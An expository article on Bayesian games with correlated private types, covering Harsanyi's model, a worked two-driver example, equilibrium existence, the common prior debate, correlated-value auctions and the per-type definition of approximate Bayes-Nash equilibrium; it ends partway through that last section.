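# Games with Correlated Private Types and Approximate Bayes-Nash Equilibrium

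## How the game is set up: types, a common prior and expected costs

A Bayesian game models a situation in which several players each choose an action without knowing everything that matters about the others. Each player has some private knowledge, called their *type*, such as what an object for sale is worth to them, what a job would cost them, or what their survey of a site found. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a collection of plans, one per player, in which no player can lower their expected cost by changing only their own plan. In an *approximate* Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a player may be able to lower their expected cost this way, but by no more than a limit called the slack, written ε.

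Types are often correlated. For example, a firm whose survey of an oil field looks promising has reason to expect that its rivals' surveys look promising too. A player's own type is then evidence about the other players' types, so the player's beliefs about them depend on its own type.

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist at Berkeley, published the model in three parts in 1967 and 1968, and received the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this and other work. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, by Hellman and Levy, lists signalling, principal-agent problems, adverse selection and the provision of public goods among the fields that now depend on the model, and describes the list as very partial.

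### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's production costs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, used this case to show what had held back the theory of such games. Firm 2's price depends on its costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about those costs to predict the price. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about what firm 2 believes that firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

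Firm 1's belief about firm 2's costs is a probability distribution over cost functions. Its belief about firm 2's belief is a distribution over such distributions, and each further level adds another layer of distributions. With n players, each must form n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order beliefs. Robert Aumann had shown that one can define these objects rigorously, but Harsanyi objected that any theory built directly on them would be too cumbersome to use.

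Harsanyi solved this problem by replacing the game with a different one. Before anyone moves, chance (which game theorists call "nature") draws a list of types, one for each player, from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then sees only their own type. In the price war, the draw determines each firm's costs and finances, and how much it has found out about its rival. A player's type contains everything they know that is not common knowledge, including what they know about the other players.

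After the swap, every player knows the rules of the game and is unsure only of how a chance move came out, as card players are unsure of one another's hands. Game theorists say that a player who does not know the rules, including the payoffs, has *incomplete* information, and that a player who does not know how some earlier move came out has *imperfect* information. By 1967 they had written a great deal about imperfect information and very little about incomplete information, so turning incomplete information into imperfect information solved most of the problem. The swap rests on the postulate that a player who privately puts the chance of something at 0.8 behaves exactly as they would if they knew the objective chance to be 0.8.

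The distribution still determines each player's infinite hierarchy of beliefs about the others' beliefs. To find out what a player of a given type thinks the others think, one conditions the distribution on that type, looks at each type the others might have, and conditions again. Manea's *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the formulas by which every type generates such a hierarchy, with levels that automatically agree with each other. Manea also cites a 1993 result by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel that a rich enough set of types can represent every hierarchy whose levels do not contradict each other, provided the players take it for granted that one another's beliefs are coherent in this way.

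Harsanyi argued that a model of uncertainty about costs can also represent uncertainty about which options a player has. We can give the player every option in every case and attach a prohibitively high cost to an option wherever it is unavailable. The player will never choose it in those cases, so the effect is the same as removing it.

The lottery is a modelling device that can be pictured in several ways. In the version above, a fixed set of players receive random attributes. Harsanyi also described populations of potential players with different attributes, from which the lottery draws the people who will play. Reinhard Selten suggested a third version to Harsanyi in private communication. It treats every possible type of every player as a separate player who chooses in advance, and the lottery then decides which of them are active. If player 1 has three possible types and player 2 has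 two, Selten's game has five players. Most existence proofs and many computations use this version. Its payoffs differ from the original ones by a factor equal to the probability that the lottery picks the given type. Harsanyi thought this harmless because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change the exact equilibria, but it does change the size of a given slack.

The *common prior*, the single distribution that everybody knows and starts from, is the demanding assumption in this setup. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 13*, give Harsanyi's reason for it, which is that differences in players' beliefs should come from an objective mechanism that hands out information, not from different starting beliefs. This view became known as the "Harsanyi doctrine". Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, calls the common prior a strong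 assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that two players who share a prior may assign different probabilities to the same event after seeing their own types, but it can never be common knowledge between them that they do.

Harsanyi acknowledged that some sets of beliefs fit no common prior. Beliefs are *consistent* if they can all be derived from a single distribution by conditioning, and *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* shows that this distribution is essentially unique when it exists. Inconsistent beliefs need separate treatment, and Selten's version can accommodate them because it needs only a belief for each type.

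Independent types are therefore a special case of the model, which generally allows types to be correlated. Harsanyi observed in a footnote to the first instalment that the prior usually does not factor into a separate distribution for each player, so nature must draw all the players' types together. In *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) likewise point out that the games in which players' beliefs are consistent are the games with correlated types.

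### The finite game and its costs

A finite Bayesian game consists of

- players 1, …, n;
- for each player i, a finite set of types Tᵢ and a finite set of actions Aᵢ;
- a prior p, which gives the probability p(t) of each type profile t = (t₁, …, tₙ);
- for each player i, a cost cᵢ(a, t) for every combination of an action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a type profile t.

The notation t₋ᵢ means the types of everyone except player i, and a₋ᵢ means their actions. A player's cost may depend on everybody's type, since another firm's survey can carry information about what the oil field is worth to any firm. Often the cost does not depend on the other players' types. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) notes that when a type only expresses a player's own preferences, it is more natural to let the payoff depend on that type alone.

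A *strategy* sᵢ assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each of player i's types. A strategy that never randomises is *pure*. When players randomise, they do so independently of each other, so any correlation in their behaviour comes from their types.

A player's rule has to cover every type they could have, even though they know their own. Osborne and Rubinstein's reason is that the other players don't know it, so they act on what they expect from this player across all the types they think possible. To predict what the others will do, the player has to consider the whole rule. A hurried driver, for example, has to consider what they would have done if relaxed, because the other drivers don't know that they are hurried.

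On learning the type tᵢ, player i conditions the prior on it. Write pᵢ(tᵢ) for the total probability of that type, which is the sum of p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) over all t₋ᵢ. The *posterior* is then

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / pᵢ(tᵢ).

The formula is undefined for a type of probability zero. Osborne and Rubinstein assume that no such types exist. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues allow them but impose conditions only on values that a bidder observes with positive probability. The choice matters little in a finite game, because a type that never occurs doesn't affect anyone's expected cost.

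The *per-type expected cost* of an action is what a player of a given type expects to pay for it:

Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · E[cᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ, t)], summed over all t₋ᵢ.

When the other players' types are fixed, their strategies determine the probability of each combination of actions a₋ᵢ, and E is the average cost under those probabilities. The player's expected cost is the average of E over the others' types, weighted by the posterior. If the player mixes several actions, the cost of the mix is the average of their costs, weighted by the probability of each action. This expected cost is called the *interim* cost because the player has learned their own type but nobody else's.

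The *average expected cost* belongs to the moment before the player learns anything:

Cᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(tᵢ) · Cᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ), summed over all tᵢ.

The literature calls this average the *ex ante* cost, because it is taken before players learn their types. Hellman and Levy describe a widely accepted view that this earlier stage is a fiction, since players in reality simply find themselves with their types, and that it serves to help us work out how they reason. Harsanyi was uneasy about it too. A player who minimises the average cost seems to commit to a full plan before learning their type, whereas a player in the game being modelled commits afterwards. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), he gives a numerical example of a cooperative game that the earlier-commitment version represents badly, but he considers that version useful for finding equilibria.

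Now let a player of type tᵢ look back at their plan and ask how much they could have saved. That is the type's *regret*:

rᵢ(tᵢ) = Cᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) − min over a of Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ).

The minimum is over single actions only. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that this is enough, because the cost of a mix of actions is an average of their costs and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them. For the same reason, regret is never negative.

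An exact *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies in which rᵢ(tᵢ) = 0 for every player i and every type tᵢ of positive probability. This means that a player with any such type uses only actions that minimize expected cost, given the player's posterior and the others' strategies.

Much of the literature uses payoffs to maximise instead of costs to minimise. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) works with losses and converts them to payoffs by reversing the sign. Minima then become maxima, "costs at most ε more than the best alternative" becomes "earns at most ε less", and regret keeps its value. Rescaling, however, does change regret. Measuring costs in cents instead of euros multiplies every regret by 100 without changing any player's situation, so a value of ε is meaningful only relative to the cost range, which is the largest possible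 cost minus the smallest. Many papers avoid this problem by fixing the scale in advance, as the 2023 paper on Bayes correlated equilibria does by requiring all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

### Two drivers

Two drivers set off for the same harbour, and each must choose between a main road and a side road. Each driver is either hurried (H) or relaxed (R) and knows which. They tend to be hurried on the same days, perhaps because the same ferry is about to leave. The prior is:

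| | Driver 2 hurried | Driver 2 relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 hurried | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Driver 1 relaxed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The main road is fast but narrow. A driver who takes it alone has a cost of 1, but if both drivers take it, each has a cost of 5. The side road is slow but never crowded, and taking it has a cost of 4 for a hurried driver and 2 for a relaxed one.

A driver is hurried with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The posterior probability that the other driver is hurried is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for a hurried driver and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for a relaxed one. These two numbers determine the whole hierarchy of beliefs, meaning what each driver believes about the other's type, about the other's beliefs, and so on at every level. For example, a hurried driver believes with probability 0.8 that the other driver is hurried and so assigns probability 0.8 to the first driver being hurried,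 and with probability 0.2 that the other is relaxed and assigns it only 0.2.

Let q be the probability a driver assigns to the other driver taking the main road. The expected cost of the main road is then 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. A hurried driver compares this with 4 and prefers the main road if q is below 3/4. A relaxed driver compares it with 2 and prefers the main road if q is below 1/4.

A natural rule would be for hurried drivers to take the main road and relaxed drivers the side road. Suppose both drivers follow it.

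- A hurried driver believes that the other is hurried, and so on the main road, with probability 0.8. The main road costs 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The side road would cost 4.
- A relaxed driver pays 2 on the side road. The other driver is on the main road with probability 0.2, so the main road would cost 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8.

Both types have a regret of 0.2 under this rule, because hurried drivers take the road when it is likely to be crowded and relaxed drivers avoid it when it is likely to be free. The rule is not an equilibrium, but it is close to one, since the regret is only a twentieth of the game's cost range of 5 − 1 = 4.

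To find an exact equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy, let hurried drivers take the main road with probability h and relaxed drivers with probability r. A driver randomises willingly only if the two roads cost the same, so q must equal 3/4 for a hurried driver and 1/4 for a relaxed one:

0.8h + 0.2r = 0.75

0.2h + 0.8r = 0.25

Adding the equations gives h + r = 1. Substituting r = 1 − h in the first equation gives 0.6h = 0.55, so h = 11/12 and r = 1/12. Hurried drivers therefore take the main road eleven times in twelve, and relaxed drivers take it once in twelve. Both types are indifferent between the roads, since the expected cost on either road is 4 for hurried drivers and 2 for relaxed drivers.

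No other symmetric equilibrium exists. If hurried drivers never used the main road, q would be at most 0.2 for a hurried driver, who would then want to use it. If they always used it, q would be at least 0.8, and they would want to leave. So h lies strictly between 0 and 1, and hurried drivers must be indifferent. Given this indifference, r cannot be 0, because h would be 15/16 and q for a relaxed driver only 3/16, so relaxed drivers would want to use the main road. Nor can r be 1, because the main road would then be far too crowded for them.

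Asymmetric equilibria are simpler. In one, driver 1 always takes the main road and driver 2 never does. Driver 1's cost is 1, the lowest in the game. Driver 2 would have a cost of 5 on the main road, so they stay on the side road, where their cost is 4 or 2, depending on their type. Swapping the drivers gives another equilibrium. In both, each driver takes the same road whether hurried or relaxed.

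In another pair of equilibria, the drivers' choices depend heavily on their types. In one of them, driver 1 takes the main road only when hurried, and driver 2 only when relaxed. Since the drivers are usually of the same type, they usually end up on different roads. The main road costs driver 1 an expected 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 when hurried, against 4 for the other road, and 4.2 when relaxed, against 2. Driver 2 faces the same comparison as under the natural rule, 4.2 against 4 when hurried and 1.8 against 2 when relaxed, but now takes the road with the lower expected cost each time. Swapping the drivers' roles gives the other equilibrium of the pair. There are four more equilibria in which both drivers randomise when they are of one type but not when they are of the other, bringing the total to nine.

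### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

The drivers' game has equilibria in pure strategies, but not every game does. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that a first-price auction with a finite list of permitted bids may have none, even with only two bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If mixed strategies are allowed, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists whenever the sets of types and actions are finite, a theorem that Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, credit to Harsanyi.

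The proof reduces the game to an ordinary one by treating each pair of a player and a type of positive probability as a separate player, as in Selten's picture, with that type's expected cost as its cost. The new game has finitely many players and actions, so it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as John Nash proved in 1950. In that equilibrium no pair can lower its expected cost by switching, which is the definition of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Types of probability zero can be assigned any strategy. The argument holds for correlated types because correlation only changes the weights in each pair's expected cost.

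Nash's theorem itself has a short proof that fits the language of regret. Take any profile of strategies. For each pair and each action a, let g(a) be the amount the pair would save by switching to a outright, or zero if it would save nothing. Now shift each pair's probabilities towards the actions that would save something, by the rule

new probability of a = (old probability of a + g(a)) / (1 + the sum of all g for that pair).

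This rule is a continuous map from the set of all strategy profiles to itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some profile unchanged. In that profile, each pair gives positive probability to at least one action whose expected cost is no lower than the average for the pair's mix, so g is zero for that action. If the sum of g over the pair's actions were positive, the rule would reduce that action's probability. The profile is unchanged, so the sum is zero and the pair has no regret.

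The argument proves that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. It also depends on finiteness, because games with infinitely many types may not have even approximate equilibria.

### Average regret is a weighted sum

Regret as defined so far belongs to a type. One can also ask how much a *player* could save, on average, by replacing the whole strategy before learning the type. Call this the player's average regret:

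Rᵢ = Cᵢ(s) − min over s′ᵢ of Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

It has a simple relation to the regrets of the player's types:

Rᵢ = Σ pᵢ(tᵢ) · rᵢ(tᵢ), summed over all types tᵢ of positive probability.

To prove it, start from the average cost of an arbitrary alternative strategy s′ᵢ, which is the sum of pᵢ(tᵢ) · Cᵢ(s′ᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) over the types. The choice s′ᵢ(tᵢ) appears in one term of this sum and in no other. It does not alter the posterior, which comes from the prior alone, and it does not alter what the others do, because their strategies stay fixed. So the player can make the sum as small as possible by making each term as small as possible separately, and the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima:

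min over s′ᵢ of Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = Σ pᵢ(tᵢ) · min over a of Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ).

Subtracting this from Cᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(tᵢ) · Cᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) term by term leaves rᵢ(tᵢ) inside each term, which proves the claim.

In the driver example, a driver's average cost under the natural rule is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.1. The best reply to a driver who follows the rule is to do the opposite, at an average cost of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.9. The average regret is therefore 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2, which equals the average of the regrets for the two types, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2.

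If a player's average regret is zero, every term on the right-hand side of the formula is zero, because none can be negative. The probabilities in those terms are positive, so every regret is zero. Conversely, if every regret is zero, so is the average. In an exact equilibrium, therefore, requiring that no player can lower their expected cost on average is equivalent to requiring that no type with positive probability can lower its expected cost. Manea states this as a proposition, and Harsanyi's original papers include it, with the same exception for types of probability zero. The two conditions are no longer equivalent once some regret is allowed, because a rare type can have a large regret and add little to the average.

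Brown University's notes reach the right conclusion, but one step in their argument is wrong. They treat the expected cost for each type as a constant and move it outside the average over types, although it varies from type to type. An inequality between two averages does not, in general, hold for each of the things averaged. It does here only because a player can change the plan for one type and leave the rest alone. If a driver could lower their expected cost when hurried, then changing only what they do when hurried would also lower their average cost over all types.

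The formula also relies on players judging an uncertain cost by its expected value. People who dislike risk may want to abandon a plan once they learn their type. Liu shows that for such players, the equilibria before and after they learn their types need not coincide. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) recovers a correspondence between them under extra conditions. One is that the measure of risk must be strictly monotonic, meaning that a plan that is never worse and sometimes better always counts as less risky.

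## What correlation between types changes

Under the natural rule, hurried drivers take the main road, relaxed drivers take the side road, and both types have a regret of 0.2. To find out how much of that regret is due to correlation, we can draw the two drivers' types independently while keeping each driver's chance of being hurried at 0.5. Each of the four type combinations then has probability 0.25. Drivers can no longer infer anything about the other driver's type from their own, so each believes the other is hurried with probability 0.5.

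If both drivers follow the natural rule, the main road has an expected cost of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 for either type. The side road has a cost of 4 for a hurried driver and 2 for a relaxed driver, so each type does better by 1 when it follows the rule. The rule is therefore an exact equilibrium, and the regret in the original game comes entirely from correlation.

The drivers want to switch roads only if their types are correlated strongly enough. Let c be the probability that the other driver has the same type, which is 0.5 under independence and 0.8 in the original game. A hurried driver's loss on the main road is 1 + 4c, so they want to leave it once c exceeds 3/4. A relaxed driver's loss on the main road would be 5 − 4c, so they want to move there, also once c exceeds 3/4. Above that value, both types have a regret of 4c − 3, which reaches 1 when the drivers always have the same type.

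Correlation also allows kinds of equilibrium that independence rules out. With independent types, a driver assigns the same probability to meeting the other driver on the main road whether hurried or relaxed. Since a hurried driver tolerates more crowding, no equilibrium has a driver who takes the main road only when relaxed. The original game, with correlated types, has four such equilibria, two of them in pure strategies, because a relaxed driver there can expect an emptier road than a hurried driver does. The independent game has five equilibria in total, and the original has nine.

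*Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) notes that under a product distribution, each agent's posterior about the other's signal equals the prior. All types of a player then hold the same belief about the other players and differ only in their payoffs. Every player can work out what the others believe, so there is no further uncertainty in the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Under correlation, types can differ in their beliefs as well as their payoffs, so a player who is unsure of another's type may also be unsure of that player's beliefs.

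### Where correlation comes from

The most common source of correlation is a state of the world that affects everybody. Suppose the ferry is about to leave on half of all days. A driver is hurried with probability 0.887 on those days and 0.113 on the others, and nothing else links the two drivers. Both are then hurried with probability 0.5 × 0.887² + 0.5 × 0.113², which is about 0.4, as in the original prior. The drivers' types are independent given the state, but correlated when the state is unknown. If both drivers knew whether the ferry was about to leave, neither could learn anything more about the other's type from their own.

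*Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity* (Hellwig, 2022) gives conditions under which uncertainty about a large population splits into a "macro" part that everybody shares and a "micro" part specific to each player. The main condition is exchangeability, which means that swapping the players' names does not change the probabilities. The micro parts average out across the population, so a depositor who wonders how many others will withdraw their money from a bank is uncertain only about the shared part, such as the bank's health. The depositor's own information about the bank is also evidence about what the other depositors have heard.

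For the firms surveying an oil field, the shared state is the amount of oil. Each survey equals the true amount plus an error, so the surveys are correlated even if the errors are independent. If the field is auctioned, a high survey result raises a firm's estimate of both the field's value and its rivals' bids. Signals about an event can be correlated even when the event does not directly affect the players' payoffs. For example, two investors who read reports on the same company may have correlated signals even if each cares only about whether the other sells.

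### Moving the correlation into the costs

A change in the costs can remove the correlation from any finite game. Choose a prior q under which types are independent, and multiply each cost by the ratio of two probabilities, the one that the player's posterior gives to the others' types and the one that q gives to them:

ĉᵢ(a, t) = cᵢ(a, t) · p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) / q(t₋ᵢ).

A player who believes q weights each of these new costs by q(t₋ᵢ), which cancels the denominator:

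Σ q(t₋ᵢ) · E[ĉᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ, t)] = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · E[cᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ, t)] = Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ).

Each type's expected cost from every action is therefore unchanged, whatever strategies the other players use. The regrets and the exact equilibria are also unchanged.

Game theorists associate this argument with Roger Myerson. It works because the equilibrium conditions, as written in his *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games*, contain probabilities and payoffs only as the product p(t)uᵢ(c, t), so one can change the probability as long as the payoff changes to compensate. A variant multiplies costs by p(t)/q(t), where both probabilities include the player's own type. This preserves the average expected cost, but it rescales each type's expected cost by pᵢ(tᵢ)/qᵢ(tᵢ), which changes the regrets of individual types unless q has the same marginals as p.

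The ratio makes sense only if q gives positive probability to every combination of the others' types that some type of the player considers possible. A uniform q meets this *support condition* when there are finitely many types, but the condition can fail with a continuum of types. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, call the general version "absolute continuity of beliefs" and give an example that violates it, in which all the players observe the same number between 0 and 1, so each is certain of what the others saw. An independent prior would have to give positive probability to every number in the interval, which is impossible because there are uncountably many.

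In the drivers' game, let q be uniform. The factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 when the drivers have the same type and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 when they do not. The costs become:

| A driver's choice | Same type | Different types |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, alone | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Main road, with the other driver | 8 | 2 |
| Side road, hurried | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Side road, relaxed | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Under the natural rule, a hurried driver expects a cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.2 on the main road and would expect 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 4 on the side road. Both figures are the same as before, as are the relaxed driver's 2 and 1.8, so the rule still needs a slack of 0.2. But the cost range has grown from 4 to 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, so the same slack has fallen from 5% of the range to about 2.6%, even though what each driver could gain by switching has not changed.

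The new percentage depends partly on where zero is on the cost scale. Subtracting 3 from every original cost leaves the original game strategically unchanged, with costs from −2 to 2. After rescaling, they run from −3.2 to 3.2, and the slack is about 3.1% of the range. The distortion can be far larger in games with more players. If ten drivers are always all hurried or all relaxed, a uniform q gives each combination of the other nine drivers' types probability 1/512, and the factor reaches 512. A result that guarantees a slack of 1% of the range in the independent game may then guarantee very little in the original one.

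The rescaling also makes a driver's cost depend on the other driver's type, whereas in the original game it depends only on the roads taken and the driver's own type. A theorem about independent types therefore carries over only if it allows such costs. Many results about auctions do not, since they assume that a bidder's payoff depends only on their own value and the bids. Correlated auctions could therefore be harder to solve than independent ones.

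### The dispute over the common prior

So far the drivers have shared a prior and differed only in what they have observed. Harsanyi held that all differences in belief should arise this way. In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann endorsed the argument that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, a player who meets someone with a different belief should ask what that person has observed.

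Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory, on which economists base expected utility, both come from the individual's own preferences. The theory does not require two people with the same information to have the same probabilities, any more than it requires them to have the same tastes. Harsanyi's position therefore needs a principle of rationality beyond those that justify using probabilities.

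Aumann argued in 1987 that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world is committed to equilibrium. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questions what the prior in this argument represents and distinguishes two readings of the model. On the first, types and states only describe the players' present beliefs about one another. There was then no earlier stage at which the players lacked their information, so an assumption about their beliefs at that stage is meaningless. On the second, the earlier stage is real and the assumption has a meaning, but Gul considers this reading distinctly un-Bayesian. It also requires players to have beliefs about their own actions, which Gul finds problematic.

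Aumann replied in the same year that the assumption "expresses the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*). This principle concerns how people's beliefs should relate to one another, and one can accept it without supposing that those people ever shared a state of ignorance. Morris's question remains open, since someone who accepts personal probabilities will reject the principle. The principle also needs a test that can be applied to people's current beliefs.

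Betting provides such a test, because in a finite model the players' beliefs come from a common prior exactly when no bet among them gives every player a positive expected gain in every state. Suppose that, whatever their own types, driver 1 believes the types match with probability 0.8 and driver 2 believes they match with probability 0.5. Driver 2 could sell driver 1 a ticket for 65 cents that pays one euro if the types match. Driver 1 values the ticket at 80 cents and driver 2 values it at 50, so each expects to gain 15 cents whether hurried or relaxed, which means no common prior can produce these beliefs.

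The test gives the assumption a meaning but does not show that it is true of people. Everyday disagreements can fail the test. In an example from Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991), the coaches of two opposing teams each give their own side a two-thirds chance of winning, and this is common knowledge. Myerson still sees reasons why common priors are popular in applied work. They make a model simpler to define, and they explain differences in belief by differences in information, whereas a model without a common prior has to take differences of opinion as given. These are good reasons for a modeller to start with a common prior, but weak evidence about what particular players believe.

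In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Ziv Hellman rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without the common prior assumption and tries to find what still holds.

### Equilibrium when each player has their own prior

The definition of an exact equilibrium hardly changes if players have different priors. Write pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for what player i believes about the others when of type tᵢ. A profile of strategies is an equilibrium if, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every action a,

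Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · E[cᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t)] ≤ Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · E[cᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ, t)].

The only new feature is the subscript on p, which lets players disagree about how likely the types are. Each player still correctly predicts the others' strategies. Manea's lecture notes define equilibrium with this subscript from the outset. Kojevnikov and Song require the condition to hold for every type, because without a common prior there is no agreed set of probability-zero types to ignore.

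Suppose the two drivers disagree about whether their types match. Driver 1 has the beliefs of the original game and thinks the other driver is hurried with probability 0.8 when hurried and 0.2 when relaxed. Driver 2 uses 0.5 in both cases. Under the natural rule, driver 1 has a regret of 0.2 and driver 2 has none. An exact equilibrium results if driver 2 follows the rule and driver 1 does the opposite, taking the side road when hurried and the main road when relaxed. Driver 1's expected loss is then 4 when hurried, compared with 4.2 on the main road, and 1.8 when relaxed, compared with 2 on the side road. Driver 2 expects driver 1 to take the main road half the time, and so prefers the main road when hurried and the side road when relaxed.

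The rescaling works here too, with each player's own pᵢ in the numerator. It produces a game in which all players share an independent prior and every type has the same expected costs as before. Kojevnikov and Song use this to prove that equilibria exist in a wide class of games without a common prior, including games with infinitely many types. The rescaling also shows that any finite game without a common prior has the same equilibria as some game with one, so assuming a common prior restricts which strategies can be in equilibrium only if something is also known about the costs.

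Correlation can again upset a natural rule in one of Kojevnikov and Song's examples. Two people each decide whether to pay for a public good that is worth 1 to both of them if at least one pays. A person's type is their cost of paying, and each expects the other's cost to be near their own, with different degrees of confidence. The natural rule is to pay if one's cost is below some threshold. A person at the threshold should be indifferent, so their cost must equal the probability that the other does not pay. Kojevnikov and Song prove that thresholds satisfying this condition for both people always exist, and conclude that they form an equilibrium.

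The conclusion fails for some of these thresholds, because the condition checks only the person whose cost equals the threshold. Suppose both people expect the other's cost to be within a few hundredths of their own. Thresholds of about 0.5 then satisfy the condition. But someone with a cost of 0.4 is almost sure that the other's cost is also below 0.5, so they expect the other to pay and would rather not pay themselves. Someone with a cost of 0.6 is almost sure that the other will not pay, so they would rather pay. If costs were independent, everyone would assign the same probability to the other paying, and the threshold rule would be optimal for every type. The general existence theorem does not depend on this example, and the game has other equilibria.

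### What a seller can do with correlated values

Auctions provide the best-known evidence that beliefs tied to types can have large effects. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, consider bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. They identify the cases in which a well-designed auction earns the seller as much, on average, as if the seller knew what every bidder was willing to pay, so that the bidders earn nothing from their private knowledge.

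In a small example, two bidders each value an object at either 25 or 10 euros, and their values have the same correlation as the drivers' types. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid, each bidder does best by bidding their true value. A high-value bidder gains 15 euros if the other's value is low, which has probability 0.2, so their expected gain is 3 euros. A low-value bidder gains nothing.

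Suppose the seller adds an entry fee that depends only on the other bidder's bid. A bidder pays 4 euros if the other bids high and receives 1 euro if the other bids low. A high-value bidder expects to pay 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 euros, which is their whole expected gain from the auction. A low-value bidder expects to pay 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Bidders can't change their own fee by changing their bid, so bidding truthfully is still best. The seller's expected revenue rises from 16 to 19 euros, which is the full expected value of the object to whoever values it most.

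The fee works because the two types make different predictions about the other bidder, so they expect different charges from the same schedule. If the values were independent, both types would expect the same charge, and any fee that took the high-value bidder's gain would drive the low-value bidder away. With a continuum of types, the seller may not be able to match the fees to the gains exactly. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) therefore studies how closely a finite menu of fee schedules can approximate these gains.

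Such fees are rare in practice, perhaps partly because they can far exceed the value of the object. If the probability of a match falls from 0.8 to 0.51, the seller must charge a bidder about 187 euros when the other bids high and pay the bidder about 180 euros when the other bids low, for an object worth at most 25 euros. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are averse to risk or have limited liability (a cap on what they can lose).

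The main theoretical objection is that the result requires a bidder's beliefs to reveal their value. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) points out that two types may hold the same beliefs about the other bidders but value the object differently. Both then expect the same charge from any fee schedule, so the seller cannot take the whole gain of the type with the higher value without driving the other away. Earlier work had found that full extraction is possible for almost every common prior on a fixed, finite number of types. Heifetz and Neeman show that it is the exception in families of priors that contain all mixtures of their members, provided that beliefs do not determine values under at least one prior in the family.

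## The per-type definition: no type can save more than ε

The per-type definition puts the limit ε on what each type of each player can save. A profile of strategies s is an ε-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium in this sense if, for every player i, every type tᵢ of positive probability and every action a,

Cᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ) + ε.

The left side is the type's expected cost if it follows its strategy. The right side is its expected cost if it plays a instead, plus ε. Both expectations use the type's own posterior. In terms of regret, the condition is rᵢ(tᵢ) ≤ ε for every type that can occur, and with ε = 0 it becomes the definition of an exact equilibrium.

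Under the natural rule, both types of driver have a regret of 0.2, so the rule meets the definition when ε is at least 0.2. A driver who knows whether they are hurried and expects the other driver to follow the rule can save at most 0.2 by changing roads.

### Why each type gets its own limit

Drivers choose a road after they learn whether they are hurried, so the saving that might tempt them is the one they expect at that moment. That saving does not depend on how likely they were to be hurried.

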